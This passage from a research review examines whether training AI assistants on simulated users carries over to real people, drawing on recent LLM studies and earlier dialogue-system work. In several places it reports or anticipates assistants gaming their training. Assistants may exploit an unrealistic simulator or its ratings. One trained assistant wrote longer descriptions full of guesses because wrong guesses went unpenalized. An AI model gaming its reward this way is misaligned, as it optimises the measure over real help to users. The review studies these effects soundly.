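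This assistant met 61.0% of WildBench requirements, about the same as the 61.5% met by the assistant trained with a fine-tuned simulator. In direct comparison it won 49.3% of the time, with a margin of error of 2.8 points, which is consistent with an even split. It also beat all three assistants trained with role-played simulators. On this benchmark, therefore, training on single replies to real people worked better than training on whole conversations with an unrealistic simulated user.

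WildBench suits this method unusually well because both use single replies to fixed conversations. In the cross-simulator test, where the assistant had to keep a conversation going, training with the fine-tuned simulator had a consistent but small lead of 0.9 to 2.2 points on the 100-point scale. These scores again came from the judges used in training.

The 58.1% win rate shows that a training method that included a fine-tuned simulator helped, but we can't tell whether simulating users was responsible, because people never tried the assistant trained on fixed conversations. The same real data might have produced an equally popular assistant without any simulation.

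There is still a good argument for simulation, since fixed conversations can't reward a question whose benefit comes two messages later. But a fine-tuned simulator learned how people responded to older versions of ChatGPT, and as training changes the assistant, the conversations may become unlike any the simulator has learned from. Suh and colleagues warn that the simulator's messages could then become unrealistic and that the assistant could learn to exploit them.

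### Why a role-played user misleads

Most language models that play users were trained to be assistants, which affects how they write. According to the review of earlier work in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), they tend to write long, polite messages full of explanation even when told to speak as somebody else.

In the customer-service experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of those from the GPT-4o simulator. About 15% of people's messages were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain or repeat themselves, while simulators more often suggested another way forward.

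In one task, the customer had to return an air purifier. The human participant typed a name and postcode, got an error, tried again, and answered "I am not sure" when the agent asked which order it was. The conversation took eight messages. GPT-4o, playing the customer, gave the same details in full sentences, confirmed the order, specified the refund and thanked the agent, all in three messages.

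The difference between these users may even be too small, because the human participants were also playing roles from written instructions. Someone whose own money is at stake might be even less patient.

Suh and colleagues found similar differences between their own simulators. The fine-tuned one was closer to real users in message length, punctuation and rate of spelling mistakes. The simulators differed most in when they ended conversations. Role-played users almost never ended them, while the fine-tuned simulator usually stopped when the real user had. Training with a simulated user who never leaves gives an assistant less incentive to help quickly.

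The effect grew during a conversation. When the assistants talked to a role-played user, the judges' scores stayed about the same however long the conversation lasted. With the fine-tuned simulator, scores fell in later exchanges, and they fell faster for an assistant trained with role-play than for one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. This fits the explanation that the role-play-trained assistant had rarely seen difficult follow-up messages. With people, the win rate of the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator also tended to rise in later turns, but this is uncertain because there were fewer choices per turn.

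A fine-tuned simulator can still be unrealistic. Zhou and colleagues scored simulators from 0 to 100 on how closely their behaviour, their ratings and the agent's success with them matched those of people. UserLM-8B, an earlier simulator fine-tuned on WildChat, scored 62.0. The best role-playing model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Zhou and colleagues think the fine-tuned models had trouble following the detailed instructions for playing a customer. UserLM-8B put almost twice as many order numbers, email addresses and similar details in each message as people did. WildChat users mostly wanted open-ended help from a chatbot, so a model that imitates them well may still imitate customers poorly.

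Giving simulators better instructions has helped less than one might expect. Zhou and colleagues told a simulator to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but it also became more hesitant than real people, and its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They tested this on only 50 tasks with one model, so a better prompt may exist. Their result is consistent with Suh and colleagues' experiment, where the personas added little.

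It also matters which people a simulator resembles. Seshadri and colleagues studied participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria and found that simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. They also found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the user. Fine-tuning simulators on chat logs could reduce these differences between groups or reproduce them, depending on who wrote the logs. Suh and colleagues used only English conversations and did not compare groups of users.

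### Why did CollabLLM show a gain with a role-played user?

Wu and colleagues trained CollabLLM with a role-played user, and people rated documents written with it more highly than those written with the base assistant. Suh and colleagues used almost the same role-play prompt and similar writing tasks, but found no gain. The two studies also differed in many other ways.

| | CollabLLM | Role-play training by Suh and colleagues |
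|---|---|---|
| Base assistant | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
| Simulator | GPT-4o-mini, with the target article in its prompt | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with a short summary of the goal |
| Practice tasks | Separate training for documents, code and mathematics | Mixed requests from WildChat |
| Replies to learn from | GPT-4o's at first, then its own in some versions | Only its own |
| Reward | Task score, brevity and interactivity | Helpfulness |
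| Test with people | One assistant for the whole conversation | Two replies side by side at every turn |
| Measure | Ratings from 1 to 10 | Choice of the better reply |

Chance could account for much of the disagreement. We can roughly convert the CollabLLM result to a win rate to compare it with the others. Suppose we pick one CollabLLM user and one user of the base assistant at random. CollabLLM wins if only its user rated their document 9 or 10, and gets half a win if both or neither did. Its win rate is then about 59%, with a 95% interval of roughly 50 to 68%. This overlaps the 46.5 to 54.9% for role-play training in the later study. If the true effects were equal, a difference this large would still occur about one time in ten.

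If the disagreement is real, the difference in rewards is a plausible cause. CollabLLM's reward directly favoured questions. Suh and colleagues instead scored the whole conversation for helpfulness, adapting a scale that Wu and colleagues had used only for comparison. A useful question could raise that score by leading to a better answer, but asking it earned nothing extra. Suh and colleagues also didn't penalise length. People may have liked CollabLLM because its reward encouraged questions, and the simulated user may have mattered mainly because it answered them.

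The way people gave their opinions could matter just as much. Participants in the later study chose between replies before they could see what an assistant's question would lead to, while CollabLLM's users rated the whole experience, including any benefit from questions they had already answered. CollabLLM might therefore have done badly in a side-by-side test, and the role-play-trained assistant might have done better or worse if people had used it for a whole conversation.

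CollabLLM may also have gained from GPT-4o's example replies or from an extra prompt, neither of which would have much to do with simulated users. The assistants in the later study learned only from their own attempts.

The strength of the simulator and the size of the assistant look like weaker explanations, although the evidence comes only from WildBench. Larger role-played simulators did not help in the later study. When Suh and colleagues repeated the main comparison with an assistant half the size (1.5 billion parameters), the simulators ranked in the same order. They didn't try an assistant as large as CollabLLM, and none of their simulators had the finished text in its prompt, unlike GPT-4o-mini. A simulated user who knows exactly how the article should read can give much more precise answers than one who knows only the general aim.

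Neither team tested with people how the reward, GPT-4o's examples, the target article or the rating method affected the results. A new experiment could separate the simulator's effect from some of these by training CollabLLM with a fine-tuned simulator and leaving its reward unchanged. If people liked this version and the original equally, the simulator probably wouldn't explain the difference between the studies.

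### Simulators that also rate the assistant

In the experiments so far, one model plays the user and another judges the conversation. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) combines the two roles. Before each new user message, the simulator writes a short assessment of the assistant's last reply, which includes a thought, a rating from 1 to 5, and whether the user is about to criticise, praise or carry on. The assistant never receives the assessment, but the rating can serve as the assistant's reward.

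The idea makes sense because real users often don't state their opinions. Someone who gets a poor answer may just rephrase the request. For the same reason, WildChat contains no record of what its users thought, so Naous and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro infer the assessments from the conversations. The simulator therefore learned one language model's guesses about people's opinions.

Training brought the simulator's ratings closer to people's opinions, but they remained a rough guide. The ratings were compared with those that people had given in 909 existing conversations about mathematics and document writing. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation, the smallest trained simulator scored 0.38, compared with 0.24 for a role-played simulator of the same size. For documents alone, the trained simulator scored 0.27.

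Naous and colleagues then used this simulator to train a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant and tested it on WildBench:

| Simulator and source of reward | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| No training (base assistant) | 28.8% |
| Role-played, separate judge | 39.8% |
| Role-played, its own rating | 40.5% |
| Fine-tuned, separate judge | 40.6% |
| Fine-tuned with assessments, separate judge | 41.1% |
| Fine-tuned with assessments, its own rating | 41.4% |

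The clearest advantage of doing without the judge was that it cut the estimated computation by more than half, from 5.48 × 10¹⁹ to 2.45 × 10¹⁹ operations, and the result was about as good.

The table also weakens the case that the kind of simulator matters a lot. With a separate judge, ordinary fine-tuning beat role-play by only 0.8 points, about as much as the scores varied when Naous and colleagues sampled new answers from the same assistant. In the closest comparison by Suh and colleagues, which used an assistant of the same size and real openings for both simulators, the difference was 5.1 points. Naous and colleagues describe the two sets of results as consistent, but they match only in how the simulators rank, not in the size of the difference.

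The contrast may have come from how the two studies gave rewards. Naous and colleagues rated every reply, whereas Suh and colleagues gave one score for the whole conversation. More frequent feedback may make it easier for an assistant to learn from a poor simulator. The simulators also came from different language models and had different prompts, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

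No real people used the assistants that Naous and colleagues trained. Their human ratings came from older conversations with other assistants, and a language model scored the WildBench replies. Testing on people is especially important for this method because an assistant that finds a flaw in the simulator can exploit both the simulated user's behaviour and the reward.

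## Can practice on simulated answers improve a result that is measured, not just rated?

People liked CollabLLM and the assistant trained with a fine-tuned simulator, but neither study scored the texts people wrote. Pranav M R and colleagues chose a task whose result a computer can score. Participants tried to recreate a photograph with an image generator, and an assistant asked them questions, then wrote the final description for the generator. The pictures were closer to the photograph when the assistant had practised on simulated users. The improvement was small, and much smaller than in simulation, but people also answered fewer questions and finished sooner.

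### What a question is worth

A question is worth asking if the answer is likely to improve the outcome. Suppose someone wants a picture of a family having breakfast. If it is for a furniture catalogue, the assistant should ask about the table before it asks about the food. Pranav M R and colleagues express this with a formula from decision theory for the value of information:

*V*(*a* | *h*) = Eₒ[ max E(*U*(*y*) | *h*, *a*, *o*) ] − max E(*U*(*y*) | *h*)

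Here *h* is the conversation so far, *a* is the question, *o* is the user's answer, and *y* is the description the assistant finally writes. *U*(*y*) is how well *y* matches what the user wants, E is an expected value, and each "max" is taken over the descriptions the assistant could write. The first term is the best result the assistant can expect once it has the answer, averaged over the answers the user might give. The last term is the best result it can expect if it stops asking now.

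An assistant can't calculate this exactly for a real request because it doesn't know what the user left out, but in training the researchers know because they hid the details themselves. They started from DOCCI, a collection of photographs with long human-written descriptions, and kept only descriptions with at least 20 separate facts, which left 479 of the first 2,000. A language model rated each fact's importance from 0 to 1. A program then randomly chose which facts to hide, with a higher chance of hiding important ones.

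One of the resulting requests describes a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a dark pole, with two birds on a light pole nearby, but doesn't mention what the sign shows. The real example has eight hidden details, but five are enough to show how the method works. The importance ratings in the table are real, but the chances that the assistant would guess each detail from the request alone are invented.

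| Hidden detail | Importance | Chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| The sign shows a black horse and buggy | 0.9 | 20% |
| The horse and buggy face right | 0.7 | 10% |
| The sky is blue | 0.7 | 60% |
| There is a tree | 0.5 | 40% |
| The sign is weathered | 0.6 | 30% |

Without asking anything, the assistant would get, on average, (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.3) / 5 = 0.32 of the hidden details right. If it asks what the sign shows, it will know the first detail, and its chance of guessing the direction rises to 50% because it no longer has to guess the horse and buggy as well. The expected share becomes (1 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.3) / 5 = 0.56, so the question is worth 0.24. Asking about the sky is worth only 0.08, since the assistant would probably have guessed blue anyway.

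The order of the questions matters too. Asking which way the figure on the sign faces is worth 0.02 at the start, but 0.10 once the assistant knows what the figure is. If the assistant asks about the figure, its direction and the sky, in that order, it gains 0.24 + 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.42, which raises its expected share to 0.74. As long as the assistant makes good use of the answers, the values of its questions add up to the change in the expected result from start to end. Training can therefore favour valuable questions by rewarding only the final result, without estimating the value of each question.

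Now suppose the assistant may ask five questions, one for each hidden detail. The simulated user is Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. It should answer only what the assistant asks and pick the most relevant point if a question covers several. The assistant's first three questions recover the horse and buggy, the direction and the blue sky. Its fourth asks whether there is anything else to add, and the simulated user tells it to ask about one specific thing. Its fifth asks what the pole is made of. The description doesn't mention this, so the simulated user has no preference.

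When writing its description, the assistant follows an instruction to fill any gaps with likely choices, so it adds a tree and makes the sign look new. The judge finds four of the five hidden details, so the reward is 0.8. Weighting the details by importance would give 2.8 / 3.4 = 0.82. Pranav M R and colleagues trained with the unweighted reward and found that weighting did not change the assistants' ranking.

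The assistant gets the same reward for its lucky guess about the tree as it would have for a good question. The judge checks only for hidden details, so inventing a second sign would not have changed the reward either.

### What the assistant learned in simulation

Pranav M R and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. One practised with a patient simulated user who answered every question, and the other with an impatient one who could stop at any point. The researchers tested both on 78 new photographs, each with an average of eight or nine hidden details. The table gives the share of hidden details that appeared in the final description. The two approximate figures are calculated from the differences the researchers report.

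| Test with simulated users | Base assistant | Trained with patient user | Trained with impatient user |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions allowed | 14.8% | 13.6% | 18.2% |
| One question per hidden detail, patient user | 27.7% | 78.2% | 76.4% |
| One question per hidden detail, impatient user | about 28% | 69.1% | 65.9% |
| Assistant may stop when it likes, impatient user | about 13% | 61.9% | 57.7% |

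Training with a patient user raised recovery by 50.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 43.8 to 57.3) when the assistant was tested with a patient user and a fixed number of questions. The same training made almost no difference when the assistant could not ask anything (−1.2 points, interval −3.5 to 1.2), so the improvement came from the conversation and not from better guessing.

Compared with guessing alone, asking questions added about 13 points for the base assistant and about 65 for the trained one. The base assistant recovered no more from a user who answered every question than from one who gave up early, so its later questions were almost useless.

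Pranav M R and colleagues had expected practice with impatient users to teach an assistant to ask its most valuable questions first. But even when the user was impatient, the version trained with a patient user recovered slightly more than the version trained with an impatient one. The version trained with an impatient user also wrote final descriptions about 130 words longer than the base assistant's, while the other version's were about the same length as the base assistant's. Longer descriptions leave room for more guesses, and wrong guesses aren't penalized. This may be why the version trained with an impatient user improved by 3.4 points even when it couldn't ask questions.

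Training didn't teach either version when to stop asking questions, because the assistant never made that decision during practice. In the tests where they could choose, both versions usually asked too few, and they recovered 7 to 13 points less than with a fixed number of questions.

The trained assistants learned to ask for more in each question. When the number of questions was fixed, their questions were 22 to 37 words longer than the base assistant's, and the simulator's answers were 7 to 10 words longer. Pranav M R and colleagues had a language model check the simulator's 667 answers to the version trained with a patient user. In 31% of them, the simulator revealed two or more hidden details, although its instructions allowed only one. It rarely volunteered anything unrelated to the question, and most of what it revealed answered questions about a general topic, such as the background.

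Asking broad questions may be a sensible strategy, since real people can answer them too. But the reward encouraged it by limiting only the number of questions and not penalizing their length. A statistical comparison that holds the number of questions and the length of questions, answers and final descriptions equal reduces the 51-point advantage to about 28 points. This adjustment is probably too large, because a good question also draws a longer answer, but some of the improvement came from putting more into each exchange.

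### The test with 76 people

The researchers then tested the version trained with a patient user on 76 people, who completed 456 rounds. They preregistered the study, filing their plan before collecting the data, but later relaxed a rule for excluding people based on how long they took. The change affected three participants.

In each round, the participant saw a photograph and wrote a prompt for the image generator. The assistant then asked up to 15 questions, one at a time, and the participant could stop after any of them. The photograph stayed on screen throughout, but the generated image appeared only at the end. Everyone did three rounds with each assistant, in random order and with a different photograph each time. The instructions did not mention that there were two assistants.

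To score a round, the researchers generated one picture from the participant's first prompt and another from the assistant's final description, then used an embedding model to calculate how much closer the second picture was to the photograph. An embedding model turns a picture or text into a long list of numbers representing its content. The lists for similar pictures point in similar directions, and cosine similarity measures how closely those directions agree, with 1 meaning the same direction. The researchers also compared the participant's prompt and the final description with the photograph's original description, which participants never saw.

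| Average per round | Base assistant | Trained assistant | Difference at an equal number of answers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in picture similarity | 0.0085 | 0.0160 | 0.0141 (0.0045 to 0.0237) |
| Gain in text similarity | 0.0177 | 0.0350 | 0.0337 (0.0159 to 0.0515) |
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 | – |
| Time in seconds | 534 | 440 | 2 (about −59 to 63) |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 | 190 (135 to 245) |

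The gain in picture similarity was almost twice as large with the trained assistant, a difference of 0.0075. The published standard error gives a rough 95% interval of 0.001 to 0.014. Pranav M R and colleagues emphasise a larger difference, 0.0141, which comes from comparing rounds with the same photograph and the same number of answers. That comparison is a better measure of the questions' quality, but people gave the trained assistant fewer answers, so 0.0075 better describes the benefit they got.

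This outcome is also fairly independent of the training reward, because it is based on comparing finished pictures with a photograph, while the reward was based on counting details in a text. An assistant that had only learned to score well with the judge would have had no obvious advantage.

It is hard to tell from a similarity score whether 0.0075 is a lot. The choice of assistant accounts for 0.8% of the round-to-round variation in picture gains, or a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations. If the gains follow a bell curve and we pick one round with each assistant at random, the trained assistant will have the larger gain about 55% of the time.

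For comparison, in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024), 1,893 people recreated pictures with different versions of the image generator DALL-E. Those using DALL-E 3 came closer to the target than those using DALL-E 2, by 0.0164 in cosine similarity, or about 0.19 standard deviations. The two studies' similarity scores come from different embedding models, so we can't compare them directly. The standard deviations also describe somewhat different things, improvement within a round in one study and similarity itself in the other. As a rough guide, though, practice on simulated users helped about as much as upgrading from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3.

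Rounds with the trained assistant were 94 seconds (18%) shorter on average, entirely because people answered fewer questions. Each additional answer took about 46 seconds, and rounds with the same number of answers took about the same time with either assistant.

At an equal number of answers, the trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer than the base assistant's (interval 19 to 23), and people's answers were about 17 words longer (11 to 22). People still took less time with the trained assistant, possibly because they spent less of it waiting. The base assistant generated about twice as much text per round, mostly hidden reasoning.

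The trained assistant also tended to ask broader questions. The base assistant often asked yes-or-no questions about small points, such as whether the sun was directly above a boat, while the trained one more often asked what the background or foreground should include. People replied to the trained assistant with fuller descriptions and fewer phrases like "I think maybe". These observations come from a language model's summaries of the conversations, so they are less reliable than the counts.

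### How much of the simulated gain reached people?

The most striking simulated result, the rise from 27.7% to 78.2%, has no counterpart in the human test because people wrote their own prompts, so there was no list of hidden details to count. Picture and text similarity are the only outcomes measured in both settings.

The simulated condition closest to the test with people had an impatient user and a fixed number of questions. In that condition, the trained assistant's advantage over the base assistant was about 0.040 for pictures and 0.139 for text. With people, it was 0.0075 and 0.0173, roughly a fifth and an eighth as large.

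However, these fractions are a poor measure of how well the training transferred, because the two tests differed. In simulation, a program had removed important details from every request. Human participants could describe whatever they saw, and half of their first prompts had 74 words or more, so the assistant probably had less to find out. People also stopped after fewer questions than a typical simulated user did. The photographs differed slightly too, because the researchers used enlarged copies in the simulated test and the originals in the human test.

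Scores can also rise when people replace a simulator, for reasons that have little to do with training. In *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), five doctoral students took the simulator's place in two guessing games. The trained assistants scored higher than they had in simulation, but the students sometimes gave hints.

Some of the gain reached people even though the simulator was role-played. In the experiment by Suh and colleagues, training with a role-played simulator brought no measurable benefit with people. The results may differ because the image task is easier for a simulated user, who only has to look up facts in a description. The reward depends on those facts, so it matters little whether the answers sound human. A simulated user who must react to a draft of a blog post has to predict people's tastes, which is much harder.

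### People stopped sooner with the better assistant

The simulator failed to predict when people would stop. The researchers had given the impatient simulated user a random limit on the number of questions it would answer:

Pr(*p* ≤ *b*) = (*b* / *B*)^1.5

Here *p* is the number of answers the user will give, *B* is the largest possible number, and *b* is any number up to *B*. With a maximum of ten questions, for example, the chance that the user gives no more than five answers is 0.5^1.5, or about 35%. The formula doesn't depend on the assistant, so pointless questions don't make this user stop answering any sooner than useful ones would.

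Real people answered 2.81 questions per round with the trained assistant and 4.90 with the base assistant. After adjusting for the photograph, the difference was 2.27 answers (interval 1.72 to 2.82). Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stop when they feel they have said enough and continue if something important is still missing. They propose building this behavior into future simulators, which have access to what the user has not yet mentioned.

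But people may also have stopped because the trained assistant's questions took longer to read and called for longer answers. We can't tell from the number of answers whether someone stopped because they were satisfied or tired, and participants couldn't judge their progress from the picture because they hadn't seen it yet. A short question at the end of each round about why they had stopped would have helped.

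Why people stopped early matters because they seem to have lost some of the benefit by doing so. For the same photograph and assistant, each additional answer went with a gain of about 0.004 in picture similarity. Two more answers would add about 0.008, which is roughly the gap between the advantage people got and the advantage at an equal number of answers. People who chose to continue may have differed from those who stopped, so more questions might not have helped everyone this much. If the estimate is about right, people got around half of the possible improvement and gave up the rest by finishing sooner. That is reasonable if they chose it knowingly, but less so if the long questions wore them out.

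### Would a better prompt have worked as well?

The base assistant had the same instructions as the trained one, including to ask a short question about whatever would matter most to the user, so the study shows that training worked better than this prompt alone. But the researchers didn't test a prompt that described what the trained assistant had learned to do, such as asking what should be in the background and then in the foreground. A few sentences of instructions like these might have achieved some of the same effect. The researchers also didn't test a larger untrained model.

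An experiment with a different kind of assistant shows why such comparisons matter. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, asked 500 people to recreate a target picture. Some rewrote their prompts after each attempt. Others saw two variations of their current picture and could choose one or keep what they had. The variations were random in one version, while in another a policy trained on a simulated user decided how much they differed from the current picture, based on the number of rounds so far and whether the person had accepted the last suggestion.

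This simulated user was a simple program that always chose the picture closest to the target, as measured by DreamSim, a similarity score designed to match human perception. The final results use the same score. The table shows how much closer people's last picture was to the target than their first.

| Method | Ordinary pictures | Geometric tile patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.025 | 0.029 |
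| Choosing from random variations | 0.040 | 0.053 |
| Choosing from variations set by the trained policy | 0.053 | 0.072 |

People improved their pictures more than twice as much with the trained policy as by rewriting prompts. But over half of that advantage came from letting them choose pictures instead of finding words. Without the random variations that Vafa and colleagues included for comparison, all of it would have appeared to come from the training. The training itself added 0.013 for ordinary pictures and 0.019 for tiles. Treating the groups as independent gives rough 95% intervals of −0.008 to 0.034 and 0.002 to 0.036, so the evidence that training helped is fairly weak for ordinary pictures and somewhat better for tiles.

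An assistant may not need training to ask good questions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a program that estimates the value of each question during the conversation. It uses a language model to propose several things the user might want and to simulate the answers. It then asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

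In simulated cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of the user's preferences when its prompt included examples of other users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR has not been tried with real people.

The same experiments also suggest that letting a capable model think for longer isn't enough. In another task, answering ambiguous questions, ordinary reasoning models asked for less clarification as their reasoning effort increased. Training may also take less computation in the long run, because REVOIR has to simulate possible answers in every conversation. The assistant that Pranav M R and colleagues trained used about half as many tokens per round as the base assistant. A fair comparison would have people use the trained assistant, REVOIR and a carefully prompted model, and would measure computation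 as well as results.

### What a visible photograph makes easier

Participants in the main study could answer almost any question by looking at the screen. Many real requests are harder because the user doesn't know the answer. Someone who reports a software bug may know what went wrong on the screen but not which part of the program caused it.

In *Asking What Matters*, researchers trained a model to clarify incomplete reports of software problems, and rewarded it for asking questions that users could realistically answer. An automated system solved as many problems with the model's help as with GPT-5's, and the model asked 41% fewer questions than GPT-5. This result is also measured, and it is more practical than a copied photograph, but the users who answered the questions were simulated.

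The photographs also suited an assistant that asks questions. Only about a quarter of the descriptions had the 20 facts needed for inclusion, so participants worked with unusually detailed scenes. With a simple picture, such as a red ball, the first prompt might contain everything that matters. The study covered only one small assistant model and one image generator, and a stronger assistant might gain less from this training.

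People never judged whether the new pictures looked closer to the photographs. An embedding score might barely change when a horse faces the wrong way, although a person would notice at once. The score might also rise because of a similarity that nobody cares about. Vafa and colleagues used human judges in an earlier part of their study, and judges could compare these pictures blind in a similar way.

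Pranav M R and colleagues also didn't ask participants how satisfied they were or how much effort the task took. Participants couldn't correct the final picture either, so we don't know whether they would have caught its mistakes. People may be more likely to miss such mistakes after answering clarifying questions.

Finally, a person's wishes, unlike a photograph, often change while they are being described. Someone who wants a poster for a school concert may have no opinion about the background until the assistant asks. The question then helps create the wish, and there is no hidden description to score the answer against. An assistant trained to recover missing details might press this person for decisions they would happily have left to it.

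## Did earlier dialogue systems keep their gains when people replaced the simulator?

Before language-model assistants, researchers used simulated users to train booking and search systems on tasks with a fixed goal, such as finding a restaurant or selling a cinema ticket. Several research groups then tested these systems with people. Policies that did well in simulation mostly worked for people too, though less often than in simulation. A policy's score on the simulator used to train it was a poor guide to how it would rank with people.

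### A conversation as a form to fill in

In a slot-filling task, the system needs a few facts, called slots, before it can search a database. For a restaurant, the slots might be the type of food, the area and the price range. The user's goal consists of constraints (Spanish food, in the north) and requests (the address and phone number). A conversation succeeds if the system names a place meeting every constraint and gives every requested detail, so a program can check the result. The policy typically chooses only the type of action to take next, such as asking for the area or suggesting a restaurant, and often fills in sentences engineers wrote beforehand.

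Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues built one of the most popular simulators for these tasks and described it in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (2007). Its agenda is an ordered list of things the user still has to say. In their example, the user wants a bar in the centre that serves beer, and also needs its name, address and phone number. The agenda starts with the three constraints, followed by the three requests and a goodbye, and the simulator takes one or more items from the top at each turn. When the system misunderstands and offers a wine bar, then asks about the price, the simulator puts a correction and the word "cheap" at the top of the list. Developers can set all the probabilities by hand, so they can use the simulator before they have recorded any conversations.

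### The first trials with people

At first, researchers usually tested a policy on the same simulator that had trained it. In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (2005), Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues showed how misleading this could be, though their experiment involved no people. They built three simulators from 697 recorded travel bookings. The simplest predicted each reply from the system's last message alone and gave the simulated user no lasting goal. A policy trained with it scored 129.9 points on that simulator, compared with 108.2 for the best hand-written system in the recorded conversations. But the same policy scored only 62.9 on the most sophisticated simulator.

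A year later, Lemon, Georgila and Henderson tested a learned policy on 18 people, who had 180 conversations about hotels, bars and restaurants. The researchers knew of only one earlier trial of this kind. *Evaluating Effectiveness and Portability of Reinforcement Learned Dialogue Strategies with Real Users* (2006) reports that people believed they had completed 81.8% of their tasks with the learned policy and 67.6% with a hand-written one. The learned policy also took 11.6 turns instead of 14.9. Yet people liked the two systems about equally, giving them 2.67 and 2.75 out of 5.

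This trial is only indirectly relevant to simulated users, because the policy was not trained on any. It learned from a fixed set of recorded flight bookings, by a method that Henderson, Lemon and Georgila present in *Hybrid Reinforcement/Supervised Learning for Dialogue Policies from COMMUNICATOR data*, and a simulator was used only to test it before people did. Part of its success may also be due to the small database. The policy could skip a question when the speech recogniser kept misunderstanding the answer. Because the database held only six hotels, six bars and six restaurants, the worst result was a list of six places. In a large city, skipping a question could leave the user with hundreds.

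In 2007, Schatzmann and colleagues tested a policy trained on the agenda-based simulator with 40 people. It recommended a suitable place in 145 of 160 spoken conversations (90.6%), although the speech recogniser's word error rate was about 30%. They did not test a second policy, so the trial showed that a policy trained this way could work, but not how much the simulated training contributed.

In *The Hidden Agenda User Simulation Model*, Schatzmann and Young (2009) tested whether the quality of the simulator affected how well a policy worked with people. They trained one policy with a simulator they had written by hand and refined over several months, and another with a simulator whose behaviour was learned from 160 recorded conversations. Each of 36 people had two conversations with each policy. People thought they had completed 97.2% of their tasks with the policy from the data-trained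 simulator, compared with 83.3% with the other. The data-trained simulator's policy also scored higher on an objective measure, which gave 100 points for a completed task and took off one point per turn (83.2 compared with 72.2).

A third policy in this study was trained with simulated speech-recognition errors. In simulation, such training had made policies much more robust, but people did worse on most measures with this policy than with the one trained without errors. The simulated error rate of 25% was close to the 28% in the real conversations. According to Schatzmann and Young, the simulation had exaggerated the harm the errors would do.

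### Learning from callers instead

Simulators seemed unavoidable because reinforcement learning needed 100,000 or more conversations to train systems like these. In *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction* (2011), Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues reduced this to a few hundred. Their method estimates how good an action is partly from what happened in similar situations, and tracks how uncertain each estimate is. People phoned the system with a set task, such as finding a pub that had a television and allowed children, and pressed 1 at the end if they thought they had succeeded. The policy started with random choices and was updated after every call. After 680 calls, callers reported success about as often as they did with a policy trained on a simulator that had taken several person-years to develop.

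The same study gives the clearest early estimate of how much simulated practice helped people. The simulator-trained policy fully completed the task in 63.7% of 466 calls, compared with 17.7% of 114 calls for a policy that chose at random. Callers reported success in 85.7% of calls with the trained policy and 36.3% with the random one. Practice on a simulator therefore raised both completion and reported success by more than 45 percentage points.

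But callers were less likely to notice when the simulator-trained policy failed. When the task had not been completed, they still reported success in 68% of calls with that policy, compared with 26% with the random policy. Gašić and colleagues suggest that failure is easy to recognise when a system behaves irrationally but much harder when it behaves sensibly. Some callers may also have forgotten to ask for a detail their instructions told them to request, which left the task incomplete even though the policy had made no mistake.

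Such errors matter more when a policy learns from people's verdicts. The researchers let the policy keep learning for 2,960 calls, and its reported success and actual task completion began to diverge after about 1,500. In *On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction* (2013), Gašić, Breslin and colleagues therefore used only calls in which the caller's verdict agreed with an automatic check (1,081 of the first 1,274).

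They then tested three policies on about 400 calls each. The policy trained on 1,000 conversations with people succeeded in 96.8% of calls, compared with 93.5% for one trained on 10,000 simulated conversations and 91.2% for one trained on 100,000. The policy trained with people failed about half as often as the better simulator-trained policy, although the 95% confidence interval for the difference in failure rates runs from about 0.4 to 6 percentage points. The lower success rate after more simulated training could be due to chance or to the policy adapting too closely to its simulator.

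### Rules or recorded conversations?

A simulator that learns from recordings of people might combine the advantages of both methods. In *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to write what a user would say next, using 1,609 conversations between people and restaurant-search systems. To compare it with a rule-based, agenda-driven simulator, they trained five policies with each.

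In the cross-simulator test, policies trained with the learned simulator transferred much better than those trained with the rule-based one. They succeeded in 96.6% of conversations with the learned simulator and 94.0% with the rule-based one. Policies trained with the rule-based simulator succeeded in 99.5% of conversations with it, but only 45.5% with the learned one.

Kreyssig and colleagues then gathered 1,000 conversations with people, 250 for each of four policies. From the policies trained on each simulator, they picked the one that did best when tested on the learned simulator and the one that did best when tested on the rule-based simulator.

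| Simulator used in training | Simulator on which the policy did best | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | Learned | 91.8% |
| Learned | Rule-based | 93.4% |
| Rule-based | Learned | 90.0% |
| Rule-based | Rule-based | 88.5% |

In both pairs, people had more success with the policy chosen for its results on the simulator it had not trained with. Kreyssig and colleagues took this as a sign that policies can adapt too closely to their training simulator. But the differences within each pair are only about 1.5 points and could easily be due to chance. The 93.4% policy had also trained on only 1,000 simulated conversations, compared with 4,000 for the other three, so stopping early may have helped it as much as how it was chosen.

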